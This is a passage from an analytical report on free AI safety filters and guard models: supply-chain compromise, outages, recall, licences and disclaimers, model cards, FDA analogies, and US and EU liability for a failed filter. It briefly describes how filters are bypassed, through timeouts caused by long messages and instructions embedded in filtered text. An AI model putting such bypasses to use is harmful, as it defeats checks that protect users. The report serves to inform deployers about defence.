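The maintainers told users to go back to version 0.10.0. They told anyone who had installed 0.10.1 to treat the computer as possibly compromised and replace every password and key it could access, according to CIRCL's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6*. Deployers who had locked their version at 0.10.0 were safe from the attack, but locking a version also keeps out improvements. Always installing the latest release brings in those improvements, along with any malware a release contains. Testing each release for a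 few days before installing it would have avoided this attack, but it requires someone to do the testing.

### When the filter doesn't answer

If a filter is unavailable, an application can either stop the request (failing closed) or let it through unchecked (failing open). Cloudflare's gateway does either, depending on the customer's settings. LangChain's sample program for Rebuff doesn't handle an unavailable service, so it would probably stop with an error. If a developer later made the program ignore such errors, perhaps to keep a chatbot running, it would fail open.

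Failing open does little damage on average. If a filter with 65% recall is unavailable for a random 1% of requests, its overall recall falls only to 0.99 × 65%, or about 64.4%. But during an outage the recall is zero, and a real outage may last for hours. An attacker may also be able to trigger one. If very long messages make the filter time out, the attacker can choose which messages go unchecked.

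Even a security measure can cause an outage. After the attack on Guardrails AI, the maintainers announced that all keys for their online hub would stop working at 2 pm Pacific time on 13 May, less than two days after the malicious release. A deployer who missed the announcement risked losing the service, and traffic would then have gone unchecked if the product kept running without it.

### When a weak filter is better than nothing

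A free filter is still useful. Even one with a recall of 65% catches 130 of every 200 unsafe messages. For a small team with no budget, that may be the best option available.

Whether the filter helps depends on what the company would have done without it. Suppose the product already has a safeguard that catches 80% of unsafe messages, so 40 of the 200 get through. Adding the free filter reduces this to 14 if the two make mistakes independently, but leaves it at 40 if the filter misses everything the first safeguard misses. If the company instead drops the existing safeguard because it now has a cheaper one, 70 messages get through. A weak filter that works as its makers intended can therefore make a product less safe.

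A weak filter is also more useful where mistakes are easy to correct. InstructLab, an open-source project of IBM and Red Hat, lets the public contribute examples for training language models. *OneShield* (2025) describes a guardrail that scans each contribution, marks possible violations and holds back the automatic merge until a person has checked. A false alarm takes a reviewer a few minutes, and the project can remove a bad example later. A counselling service for young people can't undo a missed message about suicide, so the argument that something is better than nothing is much weaker there. The realistic alternative may be to delay the launch until the service has a second layer.

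Another argument for free filters is that outsiders can inspect them. Researchers could measure how often Llama Guard misses harmful text, and Boykis could examine the code of the Stable Diffusion safety checker, because both were public. A closed filter may have the same faults, but nobody outside the company can find them. Inspection protects users only if the deployer learns of the findings and acts on them. A company gets much of the benefit of openness if it tests its filter regularly, but almost none if it installed LLM Guard in 2024 and forgot about it.

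## What disclaimers say and what they achieve

A developer who downloads a free filter usually gets several statements that limit what its maker is promising. It is easy to call them all disclaimers, but they appear in different documents and differ in legal force:

| Kind of statement | Example | Whom it binds | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty and liability clause | Apache 2.0: the work comes "as is" | The deployer, who accepts it along with permission to use the tool | The maker, as a defence if the deployer sues |
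| Intended-use statement | Stable Diffusion v1-1: "intended for research purposes only" | Nobody, unless a licence, contract or law refers to it | Nobody directly |
| Use restriction in a licence | Llama licences: no use for terrorism | Anyone who uses the model under the licence | The maker, by ending the licence or suing |
| Maturity label | NeMo Guardrails: "beta" | Nobody | Nobody |

How far courts honour such terms is a separate question. A deployer also needs a miss rate that the maker will vouch for, binding conditions under which that rate holds, and someone with a duty to report faults. Disclaimers rarely provide any of this, though a certified component's safety manual is meant to provide much of it.

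### "As is"

Much of the one-page MIT licence, one of the most common for free software, is a disclaimer. The software comes "as is", without any warranty, including of fitness for a particular purpose, and its authors accept no liability for damages. Apache 2.0, which covers NeMo Guardrails and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, has similar terms in more detail. Section 7 disclaims all warranties and makes the user solely responsible for deciding whether the work is suitable. Section 8 excludes the contributors' liability for damages unless they have agreed to it in writing or the law requires it, as it may for deliberate or grossly negligent acts.

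A deployer can learn from these clauses who is likely to bear a loss, but not how likely a loss is. A filter that misses 5% of harmful messages comes with the same disclaimer as one that misses 50%. Section 9 of Apache 2.0 does allow anyone who redistributes the work to sell a warranty at their own risk. A company that packages gpt-oss-safeguard could therefore guarantee a maximum miss rate, but it would first have to measure the rate on the customer's traffic.

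Often the deployer doesn't even receive the clause. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues audited Hugging Face models labelled as MIT, Apache 2.0 or the similar BSD-3-Clause, and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Of the applications built on models that did include the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% kept the notice. Many developers therefore see only the tag "MIT", which they probably read as "free to use". A missing file doesn't prove that a developer was unaware of the terms, though, because anyone can look up the MIT licence in seconds.

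### Statements of intended use

Model cards can be much more informative. Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released in April 2026, finds names, addresses, passwords and other personal details in text so that another program can mask them. In the model card, OpenAI (2026) tells developers not to treat the filter as "an anonymization, compliance, or safety guarantee" and counts relying on the default settings without testing them as a potential misuse. OpenAI recommends testing the filter on the deployer's own kind of text before production, and human review in sensitive fields such as medicine. It also lists likely mistakes, including missed initials, uncommon names and regional naming conventions, which a hospital could use to build a useful test.

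OpenAI reports that Privacy Filter had a recall of 98.04% on a large synthetic benchmark, meaning it missed about 2% of the personal details. In a test of adapting the filter to a particular domain, its F1 score was only 54% before OpenAI trained it on a small amount of similar text, which raised the score to 96%. If precision and recall were equal in that test, the filter as released missed about 46% of the personal details. OpenAI doesn't promise the 2% miss rate for any dataset other than the benchmark.

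The advice in the card is not binding by itself. A hospital that skipped the recommended tests would not violate the Apache licence, and OpenAI would probably never find out.

Academic releases tend to have vaguer cautions. *UniGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard model, warns that good benchmark results do not guarantee safety in live systems. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) recommends using its guard within a broader pipeline and not as a complete replacement for human oversight in high-stakes settings. Both statements are true of every guard model, so they don't help a deployer choose one or work out what else the product needs.

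A model card can also refer developers to another tool that has its own limits. In the Llama 4 card, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *System-Level Protections Recommendation*, Meta tells developers not to deploy the model in isolation and to add tools such as Llama Guard. A developer who adds Llama Guard without reading further has followed that advice, but may still lack protection that Meta considers necessary against hazards such as defamation.

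### Forbidden uses

Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) let people use a model freely except for a list of forbidden uses, which typically includes surveillance and generating misinformation. Meta's Llama licences similarly require users to follow an acceptable use policy. If a deployer breaks these terms, the model's maker can withdraw permission or sue. A person harmed by the deployer's product usually can't enforce the terms, because that person is not a party to the licence.

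The lists of prohibited uses cover harmful purposes but not reliance on inadequate tools. A ban on using Llama Guard for terrorism doesn't stop a counselling service from making it the only filter against suicide instructions. Meta's policy also asks people to report bugs that could lead to violations. This request is the closest any of these terms comes to a duty to report faults, and Meta doesn't promise to warn other deployers in return.

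To enforce a restriction, a maker has to discover the forbidden use, and the restriction is often hard to see by then. *Don't Trust the Label* found that restrictive licences survived only 4.2% of the steps from a model to an application. The 0.4% that Jewitt and colleagues reported earlier comes from a different sample. StarCoder, a model for writing code, has a restrictive licence, but of the 321 applications that use it and declare a licence, 314 declare a different type. The study tracked labels, not legal texts, so the restrictions may still apply to these applications even though their users see no sign of them.

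### Previews that anyone may deploy

A deployer can tell from a label such as "beta" or "research preview" that the maker expects to change the tool, but not what is unfinished or what would have to happen before the maker removed the label. NVIDIA's README for NeMo Guardrails changed over time but never made either point clear.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) calls the two guard models a research preview, released to get feedback, but also allows anyone to "use, modify, and deploy them freely". The announcement that calls Privacy Filter a "preview" also describes it as intended for "commercial deployment". OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies that help developers turn gpt-oss-safeguard into "usable classifiers for real-world systems". A developer could fairly conclude that the "preview" label does not rule out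 use in products.

Mistral AI, a French developer, aimed its open guard model at products from the start. The company's *Introducing Shieldstral* (August 2026) lists questions about whether content is harmful and adds, "Every product that ships a model needs to answer questions like these".

OpenAI sensibly recommends using the gpt-oss-safeguard models to classify content against a policy, not to chat with users. It warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better, and that the models may be too slow and expensive to check everything on a platform. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI itself first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant content, which its own version of the model, Safety Reasoner, then reviews. In some launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of all computing power. A small company that downloads gpt-oss-safeguard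 gets one part of such a system and has to supply the rest.

The published tests are less helpful than the advice. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports accuracy and F1 scores for classification, but no recall or miss rate. The main internal test applied several policies to each item and gave a model credit only if it was right about all of them. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies there were. If mistakes were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy per policy with five policies and 93% with ten. Neither of these estimates separates misses from false alarms.

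Eight of the report's ten tables cover how the models behave as chatbots, a use OpenAI advises against. One covers 14 languages, but it scores answers to exam-style questions, and OpenAI notes that this doesn't directly assess classification. In another chat test, the smaller model resisted only 51% of attempts to make it output a forbidden phrase. OpenAI considers this kind of weakness less important because end users aren't supposed to interact with the model directly. But a filter processes what users write, so an attacker can still include instructions in that text. Groq recommends this smaller model as the replacement for Llama Guard 4, and Groq's customers would do well to test their own systems for this weakness.

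### A free filter with conditions

In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for images of child sexual abuse. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), OpenAI offers it free to organisations whose applications it approves. Applicants must have a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house. (ROOST makes free software that does both.) OpenAI can enforce this condition by turning applicants down, but the condition does not require applicants to report the classifier's mistakes.

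OpenAI also published detection rates by group in the model card. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. It therefore missed images tagged as Black 2.5 to 4 times as often. Deployers need these rates to decide how many borderline images to send to human reviewers. Like Privacy Filter's recall, though, the rates are test results and don't guarantee the same performance in deployment.

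Rodriguez and colleagues write that other developers of such classifiers publish no model cards, and that fear of criticism or even liability is a major obstacle to publishing them. Rodriguez's co-author Margaret Mitchell led the team that first proposed model cards.

### Whether anyone reads the warnings

There seems to be no study that tracks whether deployers read a filter's model card when choosing it. Most of the evidence is about whether they had anything to read, and older studies found that they often didn't. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found no card for 60.38% of 55,280 models on Hugging Face. In a sample of 378 cards, 52.4% had a section on intended use, and about 31% of those sections were empty. If the sample was representative, only about one model in seven had a statement of its intended use.

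Warnings against production use were also uncommon. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) found disclaimers, such as "not intended for production", in 11.6% of the limitations sections that developers had filled in. Nearly all popular models now have model cards, but in a sample of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that only roughly 60% covered out-of-scope uses, and that developers often mentioned limitations but seldom described them in depth.

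A warning can also be lost when software summarises the model card. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components and their properties. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), which covers about 98,000 Hugging Face models, found entries for technical limitations in 16.7% of cases and for intended use in none. The lack of intended-use entries is presumably due to how the software fills in the list, since many cards state an intended use. A compliance team that worked only from the list would not see those statements.

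People use tools outside their stated limits. OpenAI had ruled out deployed uses of CLIP, but the Stable Diffusion safety checker is one, and companies used NeMo Guardrails while NVIDIA advised against running the library in production. These cases don't show how common the practice is or that the companies were careless. A company may have read the warning, tested the tool itself and decided to go ahead.

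### "Research use only" in medical testing

American medicine has a stricter version of the research label. A company can sell kits and reagents for testing blood and other samples without Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review if it labels them "for research use only" and not for diagnosis. The label mainly restricts the seller. If the company promotes the product for diagnosing patients, the FDA can treat it as a medical device sold without authorisation.

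Clinical laboratories came to use these products on patients because many build their own tests partly from research products. Malone notes in *A New Chapter in FDA Regulation* that the FDA has long condemned the practice. The agency is concerned that doctors end up relying on "products with unproven performance characteristics", as quoted in CLP's *FDA Issues Guidance on Distribution of RUO and IUO Products*. Many guard models also have unproven performance characteristics.

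In 2011 the FDA proposed guidance that worried the industry because it appeared to make manufacturers police their customers. RAPS (2013), a professional body for regulatory specialists, reports that a member of Congress introduced a bill in August 2013 to limit the FDA's power to stop sales to customers known to ignore the label. The agency softened its position in the final guidance, *Distribution of In Vitro Diagnostic Products Labeled for Research Use Only* (2013). According to Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Article*, the final version removed the troubling language but made clear that companies risk enforcement if they take direct steps to encourage clinical use. Mullen and Gibbs (2013), in *CDRH Issues Final Guidance on Research Use Only and Investigational Use Only*, observe that most of the draft's restrictions matched what many companies already did.

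Enforcement has been rare. Gonzalez and Mullen (2025), in *FDA Abandons Its Defense of the LDT Rule*, count five warning letters about research products between November 2013 and June 2025. The FDA sent one to DRG Instruments in March 2025. The company had letters on file showing that at least some customers knew the products were only for research. The FDA looked at those customers' websites, concluded that they were probably testing patients, and disregarded the company's letters. It also cited DRG's own marketing, including the claim that a test "Can be performed also by patients".

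In May 2024, the FDA issued a rule to regulate laboratories' own tests as medical devices. Some laboratories had long argued that these tests are clinical services, not products, as Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Laboratory-Developed Tests (LDTs)* explains. A federal court struck the rule down on 31 March 2025, and the government did not appeal. (Gonzalez and Mullen's law firm represented opponents of the rule.) The FDA restored the old text on 19 September 2025, according to its page *Laboratory Developed Tests*. The agency can still pursue a company that markets research products for diagnosis. HLC's *LDTs, IVDs, RUOs, reagents, collection kits, and analytical software* describes the FDA as considering how a company positions and markets a product and how people use it, as well as its label.

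A separate federal law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, requires a laboratory that develops a test to establish the test's accuracy before reporting any patient's results. The equivalent for a guard model would be requiring deployers to measure its miss rate on their own traffic before launch.

The FDA's approach would also change how much weight a maker's warning carries. Under a similar rule for filters, NVIDIA's announcement about Lowe's would have been evidence of the toolkit's intended use, whatever NVIDIA advised in the README. But five letters in more than eleven years is a weak threat, unless most manufacturers were already obeying the rule.

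### Honest notice or shifted responsibility

There is a good case for letting makers disclaim responsibility. A researcher who gives away a guard model may earn nothing from it and can't test it for products nobody has thought of yet. If makers were liable for whatever others did with their models, they would release fewer of them, and outsiders would know less about how filters fail. On legal advice, makers might also leave figures like OpenAI's 61.3% out of the model cards for the filters they did release.

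"Test it yourself" is fair advice only to someone who can follow it. A retailer as large as Lowe's can pay people to label thousands of test messages, but the operator of a small forum, who gets the same licence and model card, can't. Some makers also withhold what a tester would need. The developers of the Stable Diffusion safety checker hid its list of concepts, and NVIDIA marks the methods behind Meta's test set for Llama Guard 4 as undisclosed. A maker that promotes a tool for use in products but disclaims its fitness for any of them benefits from wide adoption and leaves most of the risk to others.

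Which reading is right depends on the release. Nearly all makers advise testing and extra safeguards, so the wording of a disclaimer is less informative than whether the maker gives deployers what they need to check the tool and whether its publicity agrees with its warnings. Privacy Filter does fairly well on the first point, because OpenAI lists its likely failures, publishes its recall and lets developers trade misses against false alarms. With gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI gives equally good advice but leaves out the miss rate, the figure that a company relying on it as a filter would need most.

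Conditions like those on the child-safety classifier protect users better than advice does, but they only work while the maker controls access. Once anyone can download a model, nobody can check whether the people running it have a reviewer. The drawback of control is that the company can also withdraw access, as Perspective's users have found.

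## Who is liable when a borrowed filter fails

Suppose a shop that sells cleaning products runs a chatbot to advise its customers. The shop checks the chatbot's replies with a guard model that a university lab trained and released free under Apache 2.0. In the model card, the lab reports a recall of 65% on English replies and advises testing before production. A packager includes the model in a software library, and a cloud host runs it. The shop tests nothing and adds no other check. A customer asks how to clean a stained bath, and the chatbot tells her to mix bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner, which produces a toxic gas. The guard model labels the reply safe. She follows the advice and spends a week in hospital with damaged lungs.

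The shop is her best target in both the United States and the European Union. Whether she could also recover money from the lab, the packager or the host depends on where she lives and on details such as whether the lab released the model as part of a business. (She might also sue the company behind the chatbot's language model, but that claim would be about the dangerous reply and not about the filter.)

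### Negligence and the value of a second filter

American liability law comes mostly from state courts, so the details vary by state. The basic claim is negligence, which requires the customer to show that a defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and injured her as a result.

One well-known test of reasonable care comes from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. Skipping a precaution is careless if the precaution costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose 30 dangerous replies a year get past the shop's filter, and one in 50 of them injures somebody, at an average loss of $100,000. The expected loss is $60,000 a year. A second filter that costs $20,000 a year and catches half of these replies would prevent $30,000 of harm, so by this test the shop is careless not to have it. If the second filter shares most of the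 first one's blind spots and catches only 10% of the replies, it prevents $6,000 of harm, and the shop can reasonably do without it. These numbers are invented, but testing the free filter would probably cost a few thousand dollars at most, so the shop would have trouble defending its decision to test nothing.

Causation is harder to prove, because even a good filter misses some replies. Suppose a careful shop would have used a filter with 80% recall that catches everything the free one does. Of every 100 dangerous replies, the free filter misses 35, and the better one would have caught 15 of those, or 43%. The customer normally has to show that the shop's carelessness more likely than not caused her injury, so these figures alone wouldn't be enough. With an 85% filter, the share rises to 20 out of 35, or 57%, which would be enough. In general, the better filter's recall has to be above (1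 + r)/2, where r is the recall of the filter in use. The free filter's recall is 65%, so the threshold is 82.5%.

She may not need the statistics, though. If the shop kept the reply, her lawyers can run it through the better filter and see whether it gets flagged.

### Strict liability and the makers of parts

Under strict product liability, a business that sells a defective product pays for the resulting injuries even if it was careful. The customer would still have to prove that the chatbot is a "product" and that it was defective. American courts developed these rules for physical goods such as cars and water heaters, and courts disagree about whether the rules apply to software.

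The maker of a part can also be liable for harm done by the finished product. The most relevant discussion of this rule for AI is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to chatbots on the Character.AI app and died by suicide in 2024. She sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google, where the founders had previously worked. On 21 May 2025, the court allowed most of her claims to proceed. At that stage a court takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, so the order did not decide what happened.

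The court treated the app as a product for her claims about its design, but not for her claims about the ideas or expressions in it. Her complaints about design included the lack of age checks and users' inability to exclude indecent content. A complaint about a chatbot's weak output filter seems to belong with these. The cleaning shop would argue that its customer is really complaining about words, and the customer would reply that the shop chose to sell a chatbot with one untested filter.

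Under the Florida rule the court applied, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. The maker is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and intellectual property to Character.AI, and that the app couldn't have existed without Google's cloud computing. The court found these allegations sufficient for a claim against Google as a component maker.

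The order is also somewhat reassuring for researchers. Google had made public the technology behind its LaMDA language model, although in 2021 it refused to release the model. The court reasoned that if Garcia meant only that Character.AI used similar technology, she had not alleged that Google supplied a part. It compared this with an earlier case in which a generic drug maker had copied another company's label. A lab that publishes a method can rely on this reasoning, but it is less helpful to a lab that publishes a trained model, because the company using it then runs the lab's own file.

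Such a lab still has other defences. It can argue that the model wasn't defective, because it caught about as many dangerous replies as the card reported. The lab also took no part in building the chatbot. The court cited an earlier decision that designing car seats with the carmaker did not by itself make a company a substantial participant, so answering a few bug reports surely doesn't either. A consultant who builds the filter into a customer's chatbot and chooses its threshold is in a weaker position.

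It is also unclear whether strict liability covers free software. The court quoted the American Law Institute's summary of product liability law, which defines a product as tangible property "distributed commercially for use or consumption", along with other items distributed and used in a sufficiently similar way. A university that gives away a model is far from a typical commercial distributor, but a large company that gives away a guard model to attract developers to its paid services is closer.

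### Duty, knowledge and the host

In Florida, a business owes a duty of care when its activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others and it is in a position to control that risk. The court found that Garcia had alleged enough on both points. The cleaning shop clearly meets the test because it can switch off its chatbot at any time. The lab could foresee missed replies because it had published the filter's miss rate, but it cannot control a copy that someone else has downloaded. A host that runs the filter has more control than the lab, though it may know nothing about the product the filter protects.

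Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting the app's maker. This claim requires that a defendant actually know about the other party's wrongdoing and substantially help with it. The court accepted that Google's internal research on the dangers of its models could support an inference of knowledge, which might worry a lab that publishes frank test results. But the court distinguished Google's services, which Garcia said were tailored to Character.AI, from services that a company offers to everyone on the same terms. A free download and a host's standard filtering service are both offered to everyone on the same terms.

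The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims. The court was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. It drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Barrett asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are "hateful" and should be removed. Barrett did not answer, but if the answer is no, a deployer may find it hard to defend a guard model's decisions as its own protected editorial judgment.

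### How the case ended, and what has followed

Google disputed the component theory. Its spokesperson told Law360 that Google had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it" (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Garcia's lawyer called it historic that Google could be liable as a component maker. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, was critical and described the judge as flummoxed by the tragic facts and an unfamiliar technology.

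No court will decide who was right in that case, because the parties settled. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a filing of 7 January 2026 showed Garcia had reached an agreement with the company, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. The earlier order remains one trial court's reading of Florida law, and other courts may follow or ignore it.

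Later cases haven't settled the matter either:

- In July 2026, a judge refused to dismiss a suit against Google by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements its AI had made about him, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). That is a defamation case, about harm to reputation, and doesn't decide whether AI software is a product.
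- OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit claiming that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University. As reported in Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn.
- A North Carolina couple have brought a product liability suit over the version of Google's Gemini on their 13-year-old daughter's school laptop, which they say coached her in planning suicide (Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*).

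In all of these cases, the defendant is a large company sued over its own chatbot or AI model. No American decision appears to concern an open-source safety tool, so how courts would treat the lab and the packager is an educated guess. Congress could change that, and Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan proposal to make both the makers and the users of advanced AI models liable for misuse.

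### The European Union's new product rules

European law is much clearer. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. (Older summaries give 9 December, which was corrected in May 2026.) A chatbot already on the market stays under the old rules unless somebody substantially modifies it. Replacing its filter could count as a substantial modification if this increased the risk in a way the original risk assessment didn't cover.

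The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product. According to its recitals (numbered explanations before the articles), it doesn't matter whether the software runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. A business that develops a product or puts its own name on one is the manufacturer, and the manufacturer pays for injuries caused by a defect even if nobody was careless. So if the injured customer lives in the EU and the shop launches its chatbot there after 8 December, the shop is the manufacturer.

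A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, so a cleaning adviser that recommends making toxic gas is presumably defective. The customer therefore doesn't have to prove anything about the filter. The shop can't escape liability by blaming the filter either, because a manufacturer is also liable for a defective component that it chose to build in. The recitals expressly apply this rule to free software. If a manufacturer builds a free component into a commercial product, an injured person can hold the manufacturer, but not the component's non-commercial maker, liable for the component's defects.

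The shop's best argument is probably that the customer was hurt by information, which the new directive does not count as a product. In 2021, in *VI v Krone-Verlag*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that a newspaper was not a defective product just because its health column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. But a chatbot, unlike a newspaper, is software that works out an answer for each customer. The new directive expressly covers AI systems, so a court may well treat a chatbot's bad advice as a malfunction, though none has yet ruled on this.

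Some features of the directive matter especially for filters:

- If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, a court must take its failure to do so into account. The recitals give a smoke alarm as an example, and a guard model has a similar purpose. This doesn't make every missed reply a defect, since a court has to consider all the circumstances.
- A better product on the market doesn't by itself make an older one defective. The shop's filter isn't defective merely because a rival has a higher recall.
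- A product that relies on an internet connection and becomes unsafe without it could be defective. A chatbot that sends replies unchecked whenever its hosted filter is down runs this risk.
- The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, along with damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover privacy violations or discrimination by themselves. Somebody whose address gets past a filter, or who reads a racist reply, would usually need a different law.

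### Easier proof and a narrow defence

The customer still has to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once her claim looks plausible, a court can order the shop to hand over relevant evidence, such as chat logs, threshold settings and any test results. If the shop refuses, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and she shows that they are at least likely. The recitals list machine learning as one source of such difficulty. The shop can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

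A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge accessible at the time would not have allowed anyone to discover the defect. This "state of the art" defence doesn't depend on what the shop itself knew. The filter's weakness was discoverable, since the lab had published a 35% miss rate and a day of testing might well have revealed more, even if, as the shop could argue, nobody could have predicted the failure on this particular reply. The defence doesn't cover a discoverable defect just because nobody knew how to fix it. Member states can remove the defence for some kinds of product.

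Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally avoid liability for a defect that arose after the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software under its control, including a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. This exception could apply to a company still running LLM Guard two years after the tool's last release. The directive doesn't require anyone to issue updates, but a company that doesn't may be liable for the resulting damage.

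### The lab, the packager and the host in Europe

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. That protects the university lab. The position of the others depends mainly on what they sell:

| Party | Likely position if the filter was defective and made the chatbot defective |
|---|---|
| Lab that gives the model away | Not liable under the directive |
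| Volunteer who packages it in a free library | Not liable under the directive |
| Company that sells the filter as part of a paid platform | Can be liable as the maker of a component |
| Host that sells the filter as a service under its own name | Can be liable as the maker of a component |
| Host that only rents out computing power | Probably not liable, since the directive doesn't cover services as such |

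If the shop and a component maker are both liable, the customer can claim the full amount from either. The component maker has one extra defence, which is to prove that the trouble came from the design of the finished product or from the shop's instructions. This defence would succeed if, for example, the shop had set the threshold so high that the filter hardly ever flagged anything.

It is harder to tell whether free guard models from large companies are exempt. According to the recitals, free and open-source licences let anyone freely use, modify and redistribute the software. Apache 2.0 fits that description, but Meta's Llama licences forbid some uses, so a court might not count Llama Guard as open-source software at all. To be exempt, a model must also have been supplied outside commercial activity. Posting software on an open repository isn't commercial by itself, but supplying a free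 product can be, for example as part of a sponsorship campaign. Supplying software in exchange for personal data is also commercial, unless the maker uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The anonymous usage counts that NVIDIA collects from NeMo Guardrails presumably wouldn't make it commercial, but collecting email addresses for marketing might.

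The recitals also exclude "the mere source code of software" from the definition of a product. A trained model is a file of numbers that does nothing until a program runs it, and lawyers could argue either way about whether it is closer to source code or to software. Until courts rule on these points, a large company that gives away a guard model in Europe can't be sure the exclusion protects it.

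### Duties to check borrowed components

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of digital products, requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they use other people's components, including free components not supplied commercially. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in such a component must also report it to the component's maintainer. Model cards and licences rarely create such duties. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027.

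The Act is about cybersecurity, so it covers only some of the ways a filter can fail. It clearly covers checking for a malicious release like that of Guardrails AI, and probably covers testing a prompt injection detector, but it does not cover measuring how often a filter misses dangerous cleaning advice. The Act also mostly excludes services that run only on a website, so the shop's duties could depend on whether its chatbot comes as an app.

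The EU's AI Act has its own rules on suppliers, but its vocabulary is confusing. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act as amended this year. A "provider" is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system. The cleaning shop would usually be the provider of its own chatbot.

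Under Article 25, as passed in 2024, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its component suppliers covering the information and technical help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers who publish a component under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A company that borrows an open-source filter therefore can't use this rule to demand test data from the lab, even though it may need the data more than a paying customer would.

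The rules for high-risk systems also don't apply yet. The amendments postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. An ordinary shop's chatbot isn't high-risk, so the customer in the worked case would gain nothing from these rules. They could matter for a chatbot that counts as a medical device. If its provider broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred, a court would presume under the product liability directive that the chatbot was defective.

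The amendments also changed the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether some AI systems are high-risk. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the provider determines that purpose. But a maker may not be able to opt out just by writing "research only" on the model card, because the Act takes a provider's intended purpose from its promotional materials as well as its instructions, much as the FDA looks at how a company markets a research product. A component is also a safety component if its failure would endanger people, whatever its maker intended.

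For one kind of harm, the amended Act comes close to requiring a working filter. It bans AI systems that can foreseeably produce sexual abuse images of children, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't apply to this ban. The recitals list prompt guardrails and content filters as possible safeguards. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. A provider that relied only on the 2022 Stable Diffusion safety checker would struggle to demonstrate this, given the checker's published error rates.

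### Why the lab's disclaimer doesn't help the shop

The shop accepted the lab's "as is" terms when it installed the model. If the shop pays the customer and then tries to recover the money from the lab, the lab can rely on those terms. The customer never agreed to them, so they don't limit what she can claim from the shop or the lab. The lab's protection against her claims comes from other rules, such as the EU's exclusion for free software or the lack of a duty under American law.

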